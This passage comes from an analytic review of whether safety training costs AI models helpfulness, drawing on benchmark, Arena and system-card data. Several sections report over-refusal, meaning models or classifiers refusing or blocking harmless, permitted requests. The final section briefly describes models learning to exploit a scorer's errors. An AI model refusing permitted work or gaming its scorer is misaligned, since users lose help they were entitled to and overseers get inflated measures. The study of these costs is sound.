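| Entropic, parameter 5, extragradient | +6.3 | −1.5 | +0.5 | −4.7 | +0.2 |
| CVaR at 0.25 | +6.3 | +1.7 | +0.4 | −0.3 | +2.0 |
| CVaR at 0.125 | +2.2 | +0.8 | −0.4 | −1.6 | +0.3 |

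Seven of the 20 changes are negative, six of them on the two strata defined by severity. Only the entropic model with parameter 10 improved on every stratum. Four of the five models gained most on random prompts, where the average gain was 4.7 points, compared with 2.2 on conflict prompts. Horwitz and colleagues, however, describe the improvement in the tail as consistent and largest on the conflict stratum.

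The baseline used a different algorithm, which makes the comparison unfair to the extragradient model. For the worst eighth of prompts, the paper also gives results for a risk-neutral extragradient model. Compared with that model, entropic risk improved the combined win-rate on all four strata, by 8.9 points on random prompts, 1.7 on conflict, 2.3 on severe and 3.3 on mild. This like-for-like comparison supports the method more strongly than the row in the table does.

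The uncertainty is large. On the worst eighth of the 100 random prompts (about 12 prompts), the best entropic model led the risk-neutral one by ten points, but the two scores had margins of 9.5 and 12.3 points. It is unclear whether these margins are standard deviations across runs, which the main text mentions, or 95% bootstrap intervals, which the appendix mentions. A paired analysis could be more precise than the margins imply because both models answered the same prompts, though each model has its own set of worst prompts.

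Choosing the best of five tail-sensitive models somewhat inflates the measured gain. Even if all five had the same true performance, one would score highest by chance. A second test on new prompts would show how much of the five-point average gain remains.

More caution did not always help. Raising the entropic parameter from 5 to 10 increased the average gain from 0.7 to 5.0 points, but moving CVaR from the worst quarter to the worst eighth reduced the gain from 2.0 to 0.3. One possible reason is noise. With eight opponent responses, the worst quarter is two responses and the worst eighth is one, so a single odd verdict from the judge determines the score.

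The paper also reports a robustness ratio, the combined win-rate on the worst quarter of prompts divided by the overall average. Averaged over the strata, it was 69.7% for the best entropic model and 65.6% for the risk-neutral one. On its own, this ratio is a poor measure of whether training lowers win-rate, because it rises if a model gets worse on ordinary prompts while its win-rate on the worst ones stays the same.

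Combining it with the table above rules out that explanation on random prompts. The ratios there were 61.9% for the entropic model and 55.6% for the risk-neutral model. If the risk-neutral model's average combined win-rate was 75%, then its worst quarter scored 41.7%, the entropic model's worst quarter scored 48.3%, and the entropic model's average was 78%. The entropic model has the higher average combined win-rate on random prompts whatever figure one assumes for the risk-neutral average. But as the ten-prompt example at the start showed, a gain in safety can raise the combined win-rate while preference falls.

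### Extra samples or extra caution

The comparison in those tables also has the flaw noted at the start. Judging by their labels, the risk-neutral models trained against one sampled opponent response at a time, and the tail-sensitive models against eight. Tail-sensitive training over opponents needs several samples, because the CVaR or entropic risk of one number is just that number, so it will always differ in sample count from a single-sample baseline. The proper control is a risk-neutral model that uses equally many samples.

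Extra samples could help even when the update is risk-neutral. In the earlier example, response A should have a small advantage over B, with a target of +0.5 for the shift in log-odds. With only one opponent sampled, the risk-neutral target is +2 three-quarters of the time and −4 otherwise. These targets average to the correct +0.5, but each update is very noisy. Using eight samples reduces the typical error from 2.6 to 0.9, and a less noisy model may well fail on fewer prompts.

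The proper control, the eight-sample risk-neutral models, appears in the figures rather than the tables. On random prompts, Horwitz and colleagues describe these models and the eight-sample tail-sensitive models as "largely indistinguishable". Both did far better on safety and combined win-rate than the SFT and EGPO models. This suggests that much of the gain on random prompts in the tables came from extra samples.

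On the conflict and severe strata, the tail-sensitive models beat the eight-sample risk-neutral ones in safety and combined win-rate, most clearly on severe prompts. The entropic model had the best combined win-rate on the worst quarter of prompts in three of the four strata. This is the study's best evidence that risk sensitivity itself helps.

The two sets of results are hard to reconcile. Against the single-sample baseline, tail-sensitive training helped most on random prompts and barely at all on severe ones. Against the eight-sample baseline, it made no visible difference on random prompts and helped most on severe ones. If both results are correct, the extra samples must have improved risk-neutral training on random prompts and made it worse on severe ones. Variation between training runs or a mistake in the labels could also explain the discrepancy. A table comparing both kinds of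 risk-neutral model would resolve it.

The tail-sensitive runs also all sampled training data differently, drawing at least four examples from each severity group in every batch of 64. Severe examples therefore made up at least a sixteenth of each batch. If they are rarer than that in the dataset, the tail-sensitive models were trained on more of them, which might improve safety on severe prompts regardless of the risk measure.

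Training and testing also used different tails. The training tail is the opponent responses that a given answer is most likely to lose to on one prompt, while the test tail is the prompts on which the model wins least often. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of beating each opponent response on nine prompts and a 10% chance of beating each one on the tenth. Its chances don't vary within a prompt, so CVaR over opponents equals the average win rate for each prompt, and training treats the model exactly as risk-neutral training would. However, CVaR over prompts at 0.1 is 10%, the win rate on the tenth prompt. Reducing risk over opponents can still help on bad prompts if results on them also vary most between opponents, but the theory does not establish that.

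The variation in results between a model's own answers to the same prompt is the measurement closest to what training targeted. This variance was roughly three to five times lower for the tail-sensitive models than for SFT and EGPO, and it was also lower than for the eight-sample risk-neutral models. The result is plausible because training a model against itself, with extra weight on its worst match-ups, should push it toward one type of answer.

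### Consistency across strata

Horwitz and colleagues find that their best models stay near the top on all four strata and on four summaries: the worst quarter, the worst eighth, the robustness ratio and the average rank. They use this to answer the objection that a tail-sensitive model might learn to handle only one kind of difficult prompt. They argue that such a model would win on one stratum and lose on others, and that a model that had exploited one risk measure would look good on that measure alone.

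The argument is somewhat persuasive for the entropic model with parameter 10, which improved on every stratum in every table. It is less persuasive for tail-sensitive training in general, given the seven negative cells. The published ranks are also somewhat uneven. The CVaR model's average rank was 2.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so it must have placed second on two of the four strata and third on the other two. The entropic model's average of 1.2 fits three first places and one second. Some model with no risk over opponents must therefore have come first on one stratum and beaten the CVaR model on another.

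The four summaries all come from the same distribution of combined win-rates, so they are not independent evidence. A model that was lucky on the worst dozen prompts would do well on all four. The strata share a dataset, a judge and a cost model, so a habit that exploits the judge would help in every stratum. Strata from a different dataset, scored by a judge that wasn't used in training, would be a much stricter test of overfitting.

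Most of the gap between the tail-sensitive models and EGPO, an earlier method that provides much of the contrast in the figures, reflects differences in training unrelated to risk. EGPO's combined win-rate on the worst eighth of random prompts was 4.8%, but a note under the tables says the researchers downloaded that model after it had been published. When they trained the same method themselves, with one opponent sample, it scored 27.9%, slightly above the risk-neutral mirror-descent model.

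### How the opponent changes the measured drop

Differences in win rate between models shrink when the opponent is very weak. Suppose that a risk-neutral model would beat an otherwise identical tail-sensitive model 60% of the time, and that wins follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Against an opponent as good as the tail-sensitive model, the two score 60% and 50%, a gap of ten percentage points. Against an opponent that the tail-sensitive model beats 98% of the time, the risk-neutral model scores 98.7%, and the gap is only 0.7 points.

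Two of the eight opponents in the cross-play are of this kind: the SFT model at temperatures 2.0 and 3.0. Every model beat them on nearly every prompt, and the robustness ratios were all close to 100%. The models differed more against the low-temperature versions and the three outside chat models, where the ratios ranged from about 40% to 80% and the entropic and CVaR models led. Pooling all eight opponents makes any drop in win-rate against the other six look smaller. If a model lost four points against each of those six and nothing against the two weakest, the pooled drop would be three points.

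An opponent that is too strong causes the same problem, as Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) found in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*. They used each of 22 models in turn as the fixed opponent on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0, a benchmark of difficult user requests and creative writing. They then measured how closely each resulting ranking agreed with one based on every possible pairing, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical.

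| Fixed opponent | Position | Agreement with all pairings | Agreement with human votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Strongest | 0.818 | 0.324 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Middle | 0.957 | 0.514 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Near the bottom | 0.827 | 0.448 |

OpenAI's o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts gave no information about which of the others was better. On average, two models' results differed on only 45% of prompts when o3 was the opponent, compared with 61% for o3 Mini, the most informative opponent. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that detecting a model that wins 55% of the prompts on which results differ requires 617 such prompts, or 1,372 prompts in total with o3 as the opponent.

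They advise against using a fixed opponent when there are three models or fewer. Measuring a performance tax involves only two models. Comparing the two directly gives each an opponent of nearly equal strength, which makes a small difference easiest to see.

The measured tax can differ even between opponents of suitable strength, because preferences can be cyclic. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) looked for cycles in the verdicts of two OpenAI models on AlpacaEval prompts. For each group of three models compared, it counted the prompts on which the judge's preferences contradicted each other.

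| Strength of the three models | Contradictory prompts, GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Clear gaps between all three | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| One leader, two similar models | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Two similar leaders, one weaker model | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| All three similar | 8.5% | 20.9% |

With the stronger judge, contradictions were most common when all three models were similar, as they usually are in a study of the performance tax. The weaker judge contradicted itself on about a fifth of prompts however similar the models were. The contradictions come partly from position bias, the tendency to favour whichever answer comes first or second. Showing each pair in both orders made them less common but did not eliminate them. *ELSPR* (2025), a later study of the same problem, tried six judging prompts and found only limited improvement.

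Most contradictions cancel out over a whole test set. When Xu and colleagues averaged over all prompts and both orders, they found no complete cycle among 20 models, but a milder inconsistency remained. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that A beats C 69% of the time. If A actually beat C 58% of the time, there would be no cycle, but A would look much less impressive against C than against B. Such deviations were large enough that changing the baseline changed the order of some models. Comparing every pair of models and fitting one set of Bradley–Terry scores to all the results raised the rank correlation with human votes from 95.0% to 96.4%.

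For the same reason, the tax could be three points against one opponent and minus two against another. Cross-play protects against an unlucky choice of a single opponent, and the reported agreement across all eight opponents counts in favour of Horwitz and colleagues. That agreement is weaker evidence than eight separate confirmations, because five of the opponents share the same weights and two of those five are too weak to reveal much. The results of Xu and colleagues also don't show how often the small classifier that judged the cross-play gives contradictory judgements.

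### Win-rates by type of harm

A model could keep its average win-rate and still lose badly on one subject, such as medical or sexual questions, if training made its answers on that subject more cautious. Horwitz and colleagues therefore split the random and severe strata by category of harm. The eight-sample models all had high combined win-rates in every category.

The robustness ratios differed more. The table gives the ranges across categories.

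| Stratum | Categories | SFT | EGPO | Entropic and CVaR models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10 | 7–36% | 6–66% | At least 60% in most |
| Severe | 17 | 10–32% | 26–55% | At least 64% in most |

On severe prompts, the entropic and CVaR models had the highest ratios on mental manipulation, physical harm, privacy violation, human trafficking, sexual content and violence. Horwitz and colleagues infer that the improvement is uniform across types of harm.

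The categories are too small for an analysis of the worst quarter of prompts in each. If each of the 100 severe prompts belonged to a single category, the 17 categories would average about six prompts, and the worst quarter would be only one or two. If prompts had several labels, the categories would be larger but would overlap. The breakdown also covers only combined win-rates, which can hide a fall in the preference win-rate.

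*An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs* (Campbell, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) gives win-rates for individual harms on larger datasets. The system adds small sets of weights, called adapters, to the main model without retraining it. Each adapter learns to rewrite responses that contain one type of harm, and a router chooses which adapter to use. Two judges, Llama 70B and Mixtral Small 24B, then compare the rewritten response with the original harmful one, following instructions about that type of harm.

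These win-rates are closer to a safety win-rate than to a preference win-rate, and the opponent is about as easy to beat as possible. The next table shows the results for IBM's Granite 3.3 2B on prompts from SafeRLHF. "Prompted" means the researchers asked the ordinary model to correct the response, and "trained" means they used an adapter for that harm.

| Type of harm | Prompted: Llama / Mixtral | Trained: Llama / Mixtral |
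|---|---|---|
| General harm | 100% / 99% | 99% / 97% |
| Profanity | 100% / 88% | 100% / 85% |
| Sexual content | 93% / 79% | 93% / 83% |
| Social bias | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Unethical behaviour | 99% / 99% | 100% / 99% |
| Violence | 100% / 99% | 100% / 99% |

Training made almost no difference, but most scores were 99% or 100%, which left little room for one. The scores also don't show whether a trained adapter writes more or less useful corrections than the prompted model. Campbell and colleagues note that focusing on one dimension of harm can miss whether the response is still relevant to the prompt.

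Sexual content is the exception, and the two judges' verdicts differed more on it than on any other category. When the researchers trained the router and all the adapters together from the start, the 2B model's corrections on SafeRLHF won 86% of the time with Llama as judge and 48% with Mixtral. The 8B model's won 83% and 48%, and on BeaverTails both models again won with Llama and lost with Mixtral. But when the adapters were trained separately first, Mixtral was the more favourable judge on both datasets, so neither judge was consistently stricter.

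Part of the explanation may be that the category covers everything from graphic descriptions to discussions of sexual practices. Some of the "harmful" originals may therefore be frank answers to reasonable questions, which a judge could fairly prefer to a sanitised version. Training against harmful outputs is thus more likely to lower the win-rate on this subject than on violence, where both judges nearly always favoured the correction. The SafeRLHF percentages are consistent with only 29 prompts about sexual content in a test set of 4,464. Even a 40-point loss on 29 prompts would lower the overall win-rate by only about a quarter of a point.

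## Human votes on refusals and deployed assistants

Most of the win-rates so far come from automated judges. Chatbot Arena, a public website, collects votes from people. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two models, and picks the better one or declares a tie. Refusals lose heavily there, but the voters wrote the prompts themselves, and some voters wanted something harmful.

### Refusals in Chatbot Arena

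Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 comparisons. He kept only single-prompt conversations, so that each vote would apply only to the first pair of answers.

To find the refusals, Pasch searched for phrases such as "I cannot" and "as an AI model", and hand-labelled 3,500 responses from the comparisons that contained them. A response counts as a refusal if it withholds what the user asked for, even if it explains why or suggests something else. A response that states a reservation but still attempts the task is a disclaimer. Both kinds can be ethical, citing safety, law or morals, or technical, citing a limitation such as having no access to today's gold price. Pasch then trained a classifier on these labels and applied it to every response. It matched his labels on 88% of the test responses, so some responses in the groups below are misclassified.

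| Response | Number | Win | Tie | Loss | Win-rate, ties as half | Change after controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87,054 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 51.5% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1,235 | 38% | 28% | 34% | 52% | −9 points |
| Technical disclaimer | 5,730 | 30% | 31% | 39% | 45.5% | −10 points |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 39% | 46% | 35.5% | −19 points |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 41% | 51% | 28.5% | −35 points |

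Ethical refusals won outright half as often as technical ones. When the other model gave an ordinary answer, ethical refusals won 4% of the time and technical refusals won 13%.

The last column, calculated from Pasch's regressions, counts a tie as half a win. The regressions control for which two models competed, the length of both responses, how closely each matched the prompt in meaning, and whether the opponent also refused or added a disclaimer. The penalty for an ethical refusal is larger with these controls, probably because the raw figures include many comparisons in which both models refused and the voter called a tie.

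A 35-point penalty is close to the 40 points per refusal in the earlier examples. Ethical refusals made up 2.7% of responses, so a model that refused at that rate would lose about 0.9 points overall.

### What the votes cannot show

Both models in a comparison respond to the same prompt, so an unpleasant prompt cannot by itself explain why the refusal loses. But the prompts that draw refusals differ from other prompts, and Pasch's regressions do not control for topic or risk. The 35-point penalty therefore applies to the kinds of prompt that Arena models refused. It also measures refusals against another model's answers, whereas the performance tax depends on what the same model would have written without safety training.

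A bigger problem is that the voter may want the harmful answer. Someone who asks how to commit a crime will presumably vote for a model that explains it over one that refuses. That vote reflects a real preference and lowers the refusing model's win-rate, but it is poor evidence that the refusal was a mistake.

Pasch used OpenAI's moderation tool, which checks text for categories such as hate and violence, to try to separate justified refusals from the rest. The tool flagged 30% of the prompts that drew ethical refusals. Counting each tie as half a win, refusals had a win rate of 33.5% on flagged prompts and 26% on the others, which included lighthearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Pasch concludes that people accept refusals more readily when a request is clearly inappropriate. This is plausible, but the figures do not account for the opposing model's response. On prompts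 about illegal activity, where refusals did relatively well, 51% of the votes were ties, as we would expect if both models had often refused.

Refusals can also change what people ask. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) therefore models the decision to write a risky prompt together with the choice between responses. If people stop sending requests they expect a model to refuse, votes on the remaining prompts will miss part of the negative effect of refusals.

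### When the same model refuses and answers

Chat models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer it in another. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used this as a natural experiment to estimate how a refusal changes the chance that the user sends another message. In one set of logs, ten conversations with GPT-4 Turbo opened with the same request for a cartoon episode in which one character hypnotises another. The model refused nine times and complied once. Kireyev compared many such conversations, adjusting for the prompt's content and its moderation score.

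The logs covered 15 models in two public datasets. Kireyev had enough data for 13 combinations of a model and a source of traffic. In seven of these, a refusal lowered the chance that the user sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points, and in the other six the effect was indistinguishable from zero.

The adjustment sometimes changed the result substantially. For Koala-13B, an early open chat model, users were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer, but the adjusted difference was only 3 points, with a 95% interval from −6.4 to +0.2. People who write risky prompts often leave after one exchange whatever the model replies, so the unadjusted difference comes largely from the prompt. Comparing refused and answered conversations in a company's logs can overstate the effect of refusals for the same reason. Arena votes largely avoid this problem because each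 vote compares two responses to the same prompt.

The effect of a refusal varies across users as well as models. A refusal by GPT-4o lowered the chance of another message by 7.6 percentage points in general traffic, but by 2.9 points in a sample that Kireyev weighted towards risky prompts.

However, follow-up messages don't reliably show that a user preferred a response, since a satisfied user may leave and a frustrated one may try again. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo logs, refusals seemed to increase follow-ups by 8 points (though the interval included zero), and 78% of the non-empty messages after a refusal repeated or escalated the refused request. Kireyev's percentages are evidence that refusals put some users off, but they can't be converted into points of win-rate.

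### Over-refusal on harmless requests

Refusing a dangerous request may be worth losing a vote, but over-refusal loses votes without making anyone safer. Over-refusal also includes refusing borderline requests when a safe and plausible answer is possible. *OR-Bench* (2024) gives the example of a shopkeeper who asks about popular shoplifting methods to watch for them.

*XSTest* (2023), the older of the two best-known tests, is the small handwritten set on which SafeDPO refused 12.4% of the harmless prompts. *CourtGuard* (2026) gives the example of asking how to "kill a process", which means stopping a computer program. XSTest also has 200 unsafe prompts that resemble the safe ones, because otherwise a model that never refused anything would get a perfect score.

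Writing prompts by hand is slow, so *OR-Bench* generates them automatically in much larger numbers. It also has a separate set of 600 toxic prompts that a model should reject. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) notes that XSTest may have become less challenging for the newest models. A low refusal rate on it is therefore weaker evidence than in 2023.

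These tests count refusals but don't include human votes on them. The closest evidence on preference comes from the Arena prompts that the moderation tool did not flag, where ethical refusals had a win-rate of only 26%. But a model may still have had good reason to decline some of those requests.

### Refusal rates in current assistants

Developers report similar tests in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and safety. Anthropic scores benign requests separately from clear violations of its usage policy, as in its August 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.1. The later Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of the benign requests in Anthropic's test, compared with 0.05% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Those requests were all in potentially sensitive areas, and even if each refusal lowered the chance of winning a comparison by 35 percentage points, the overall win-rate would fall by less than 0.1 points.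 A drop of several points in everyday use would need some other cause, such as more cautious or less complete answers.

The 2026 cards suggest that over-refusal varies by subject and by product:

- Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5, released in July, as having among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model on single requests.
- Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests about cybersecurity much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 when people used it through Anthropic's coding tool, but Anthropic also found a higher rate of over-refusal in those tests.
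- With Claude Fable 5.1, separate classifiers will continue to block some benign uses. Anthropic expects fewer such errors than with Fable 5 at its launch, but more frequent blocks than with Opus 5.

The classifiers around Fable 5.1 are separate from fine-tuning and can block an answer that the model was willing to give. A person's vote between two finished products may therefore reflect a classifier's decision rather than the model's training. To measure the effect of training on win-rate, a researcher would need to compare the models with the same classifiers, or with none.

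The clearest figure OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra is that it refuses 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests contain no benign requests, so they don't show how often Astra refuses harmless requests or whether that rate rose. The figures also don't cover Claude Opus 5.5 or measure human preference, so they cannot establish whether safety training lowered the preference win-rate of Astra or Opus 5.5.

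### Training for the most helpful safe answer

OpenAI has tried to reduce the drawbacks of refusing by changing what safety training rewards. In earlier training, its models learned to judge whether a request was acceptable, then either answer it fully or refuse. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show that this could work badly for dual-use requests, which may have a legitimate or a harmful purpose. OpenAI's o3 model gave detailed specifications when asked a technical question about setting off fireworks from a distance, but refused with a single sentence when the researchers asked for the same information in more suspicious wording.

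Their alternative, safe-completion training, judges the response instead of the request. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning on examples of three kinds: a full answer to a harmless request, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that gives a brief reason and suggests alternatives. In the reinforcement learning that follows, one scorer rates safety and another rates helpfulness, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is

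reward = helpfulness × safety

A response can be rated helpful for doing what the user asked, or for refusing with good reasons and offering relevant alternatives. The scores below are made-up examples for a dual-use request.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer with some risky detail | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| General overview | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |
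| Refusal with alternatives | 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Bare refusal | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A bare refusal earns no more reward than the dangerous answer, so training pushes the model toward safe, useful answers. OpenAI also changed its policy on illegal activity to match. The old policy ruled out anything close to advice on wrongdoing, but the new one permits general information that would not make a harmful act materially easier.

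Yuan and colleagues tested two pairs of models. In the controlled pair, both models had the architecture and training of a model similar to o4-mini, and the only intended difference was the kind of safety training. The other pair was o3, trained to refuse, and GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training but differed from o3 in many other ways. The prompts were about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users, two-thirds of them about illegal activity. An automated grader scored every response for safety, and only the safe ones for helpfulness, from 1 to 4.

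| Type of request | Controlled pair: safety | Controlled pair: helpfulness | o3 to GPT-5: safety | o3 to GPT-5: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar | Small gain | Higher | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Small gain | 9 points higher | Higher |
| Malicious | Similar | Gain of more than 1 point | 10 points higher | Much higher |

On 620 further prompts related to biological weapons, the controlled models were equally safe, and the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher on helpfulness. GPT-5 Thinking's failures on these prompts were also milder, with 14.7% of its unsafe responses carrying a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

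The scoring rules explain part of the large gain on malicious requests. A bare refusal gets a 1, advice about safety gets a 2 and useful alternatives get a 3, so a model can gain a point or more without providing anything the user asked for. Leaving out unsafe responses also causes a problem like the one in the SafeDPO comparison, because a full but unsafe answer from the refusal-trained model did not count towards its helpfulness.

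The human ratings avoid this second problem. Three to five outside reviewers compared each pair of responses to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy.

| Comparison | Safe-completion model more helpful | Refusal-trained model more helpful | Win-rate, ties as half | Rated safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair | 53% | 30% | 61.5% | 90%, against 87% |
| GPT-5 Thinking and o3 | 56% | 32% | 62% | 90%, against 85% |

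With 2,000 prompts, the sampling error on these win-rates is about two points either way. Reviewers also tended to prefer the safe-completion models when asked which response best balanced helpfulness and safety. These results are good evidence that the form of safety training affects preference, and that a developer can make answers more helpful without making them less safe.

It is not a measurement of the performance tax, because every model in the study had safety training and all the prompts concerned safety.

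OpenAI was also evaluating its own method. It wrote the policy, chose the prompts from private data and designed the automated graders, and outsiders cannot repeat the tests without the models and prompts. The human reviewers provide a partial check, but they rated each response's safety and helpfulness in the same task, which may have influenced their choices. Unlike Arena voters, they had not written the requests, so they had less reason to want a harmful answer.

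### Refusing at all, or refusing badly

Most of the lost preference seems to come from withholding the answer. In the Arena data, ethical disclaimers and ethical refusals both raise a moral or legal concern, but responses with disclaimers go on to attempt the task. After controls, disclaimers lost 9 points and refusals lost 35. The two occur on somewhat different prompts, so the 26-point difference is only a rough estimate of the effect of withholding the answer. Still, disclaimers should have lost much more than 9 points if voters mainly disliked being lectured.

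The stated reason may matter too, since technical refusals lowered the win rate by 16 points less than ethical ones. But technical refusals often respond to prompts that the other model could not answer well either, such as requests for live data, so part of this difference must come from the prompts. If the reason does matter, current models tend to give the kind that lowers the win rate more. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, classified 70% of refusals as based on ethics, 23% as giving no reason, and only 1% as citing a lack of ability. Claude Opus 4.6 gave ethical reasons in 92% of its refusals, while GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals.

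Better wording recovers some of the loss. User studies generally find that people prefer refusals with explanations and alternatives, according to *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025). In an experiment in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), explanations raised average satisfaction with a refusal from 1.23 to 1.91 when refusals were infrequent. But across all the conditions with refusals, participants were most satisfied with genuine answers, less satisfied with made-up ones, and least satisfied with refusals.

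The results for length are similar. Among ethical refusals, Pasch found that one standard deviation of extra length went with an outright win rate 9 percentage points higher, about a quarter of the penalty for refusing. Even that may overstate the benefit of a fuller explanation, because voters may just like longer text. Extra length went with an 8-point increase across all responses, and LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) showed that controlling for length and formatting changed the Arena's ranking of models.

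In Kireyev's logs, short refusals from GPT-4 Turbo lowered the chance of another message by 16.6 points, and long ones lowered it by 9.6. If length alone explained this difference, making short refusals longer would shrink the drop by about 40%. But the model may write longer refusals to milder requests, and some long refusals may contain part of an answer.

Partial answers seem to improve people's reactions more than polite refusals do. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study with about 480 participants, direct refusals drew the most negative reactions relative to full answers, and partial compliance drew the least negative. The type of response explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found it, while the user's intent explained almost none. These results fit the preference for safe-completions in OpenAI's human test, although that test did not separate partial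 answers from better-worded refusals.

When a request allows no safe partial answer, a developer can improve only the wording of the refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the refusal but adds an explanation and constructive alternatives. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) found that language-model judges rate ethical refusals more favourably than people do, so developers who test such changes with an automated judge may misread the result.

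## What the judge of helpfulness is counting

A language-model judge and a human voter can disagree about a refusal because they give different weight to safety. Researchers usually read a preference win-rate as a measure of helpfulness. If the judge also gives credit for safety, a model can become safer and less helpful while keeping the same win-rate.

A preference score can reasonably give credit for safety, since many users want safe answers. But a study may report a safety gain and then present an unchanged preference win-rate as proof that the model is no less helpful. If the preference score already includes safety, the study has counted part of the gain twice.

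### How safety gets into a preference score

The judge's instructions are one way harmlessness can enter a helpfulness rating. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) published the instructions they gave to GPT-4 in *BeaverTails*, a sibling project of Safe RLHF. GPT-4 had to rate harmlessness, helpfulness and level of detail together, and to "prioritize the harmlessness". It was also given a list of 14 kinds of harm and had to label a single answer "flagged" or "unflagged". This format suits the project's safety checks, in which GPT-4 assessed 140 answers from each of four models. Ji and colleagues also report separate pairwise win-rates from GPT-4 for helpfulness and harmlessness, but do not say whether they used the same instructions to get them.

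The project's human annotators followed guidelines with a very different definition of helpfulness, which left out safety and correctness. Under that definition, a detailed plan for a crime ranks above a vague one, and a refusal nearly always loses to a harmful answer.

GPT-4's helpfulness win-rates seem to follow a different standard. Safe RLHF won 85.6% of helpfulness comparisons with Alpaca-7B, its starting model. In the SafeDPO study, people who ignored safety put Safe RLHF 37 points below a similar Alpaca model for helpfulness. The two studies trained their own models and may have used different prompts, but the gap is large for those differences to explain. Ji and colleagues also trained a model on Anthropic's conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. They noticed that it often declined to answer or gave too little detail, yet it won 64.9% of its helpfulness comparisons with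 Alpaca.

Chittepu et al. and Chen et al. kept the same priority in their overall comparisons. A higher win-rate under those instructions could come from safer answers, more helpful ones, or both.

A trained classifier's standard for a good answer comes from its training data rather than from written instructions. Horwitz and colleagues scored preference with a classifier trained on a mixture of safety labels and general preferences in the style of Anthropic's data. Anthropic's data also covers harmlessness, so the mixture may have included safety twice. On the prompts with the most severe violations, all the models trained on eight opponent samples had very high preference win-rates. A classifier that measured only helpfulness would probably give refusals on those prompts low scores. The high win-rates are therefore consistent with a classifier that rewards safety, though better answers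 could also explain them.

### How large a loss a safety gain can hide

Suppose a judge decides 70% of comparisons on helpfulness and 30% on safety. Its preference win-rate is then

0.7 × helpfulness win-rate + 0.3 × safety win-rate

where the helpfulness win-rate is the share of comparisons in which the model's answer is the more helpful one. A model that wins 60% on helpfulness and 70% on safety gets a preference win-rate of 63%. Safety training then raises its safety win-rate to 90%, which adds six points to the preference figure. Its helpfulness win-rate could fall from 60% to 51.4% and the preference win-rate would still be 63%.

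For a judge that gives safety a weight of *w*, the largest loss that a safety gain can cancel is

hidden loss = safety gain × w / (1 − w)

| Weight on safety | Loss hidden by a 3-point safety gain | Loss hidden by a 20-point safety gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 points | 2.2 points |
| 30% | 1.3 points | 8.6 points |
| 50% | 3 points | 20 points |

The problem is therefore much worse in some studies than in others. On random prompts, the tail-sensitive models of Horwitz and colleagues had safety win-rates only 1 to 3 points higher than the risk-neutral model's. Even if the judge gave safety half the weight, that gain could offset a helpfulness loss of at most three points. A loss that small is consistent with the finding of no large loss, and the study had trouble ruling out a drop of about that size anyway. SafeDPO's share of harmless responses was 59 points higher than that of the model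 trained only for helpfulness. If its safety win-rate rose by as much, a 30% weight on safety could offset a helpfulness loss of 25 points.

A judge that literally follows an instruction to put harmlessness first always prefers a safe answer to an unsafe one, and considers helpfulness only when the two answers are equally safe. The weight safety carries therefore depends on the test prompts. The judge decides almost every comparison on helpfulness when the prompts are harmless, but most comparisons on safety when the test set is full of harmful requests.

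GPT-5.1 seems to have behaved this way in the SafeDPO study, even though Kim and colleagues asked it only about helpfulness. It chose SafeDPO's answer 62% of the time when both answers were safe, and its overall rate implies that it did so about 97% of the time when at least one was unsafe.

### Training and testing with the same scorer

A win-rate can mislead even if the judge assesses only helpfulness. Every scorer makes mistakes, and a model trained to score highly will learn to produce the answers the scorer overrates.

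Suppose a model's possible answers vary in true quality with a standard deviation of 2, and the scorer adds an unrelated error with a standard deviation of 1. If both follow a normal distribution, selecting answers by their score raises both quality and error in proportion to their variances, 4 and 1, so a fifth of any gain in score is error. If a model gains five points according to the scorer used in training, its true quality has risen by four points, and a new judge with unrelated errors would measure a four-point gain.

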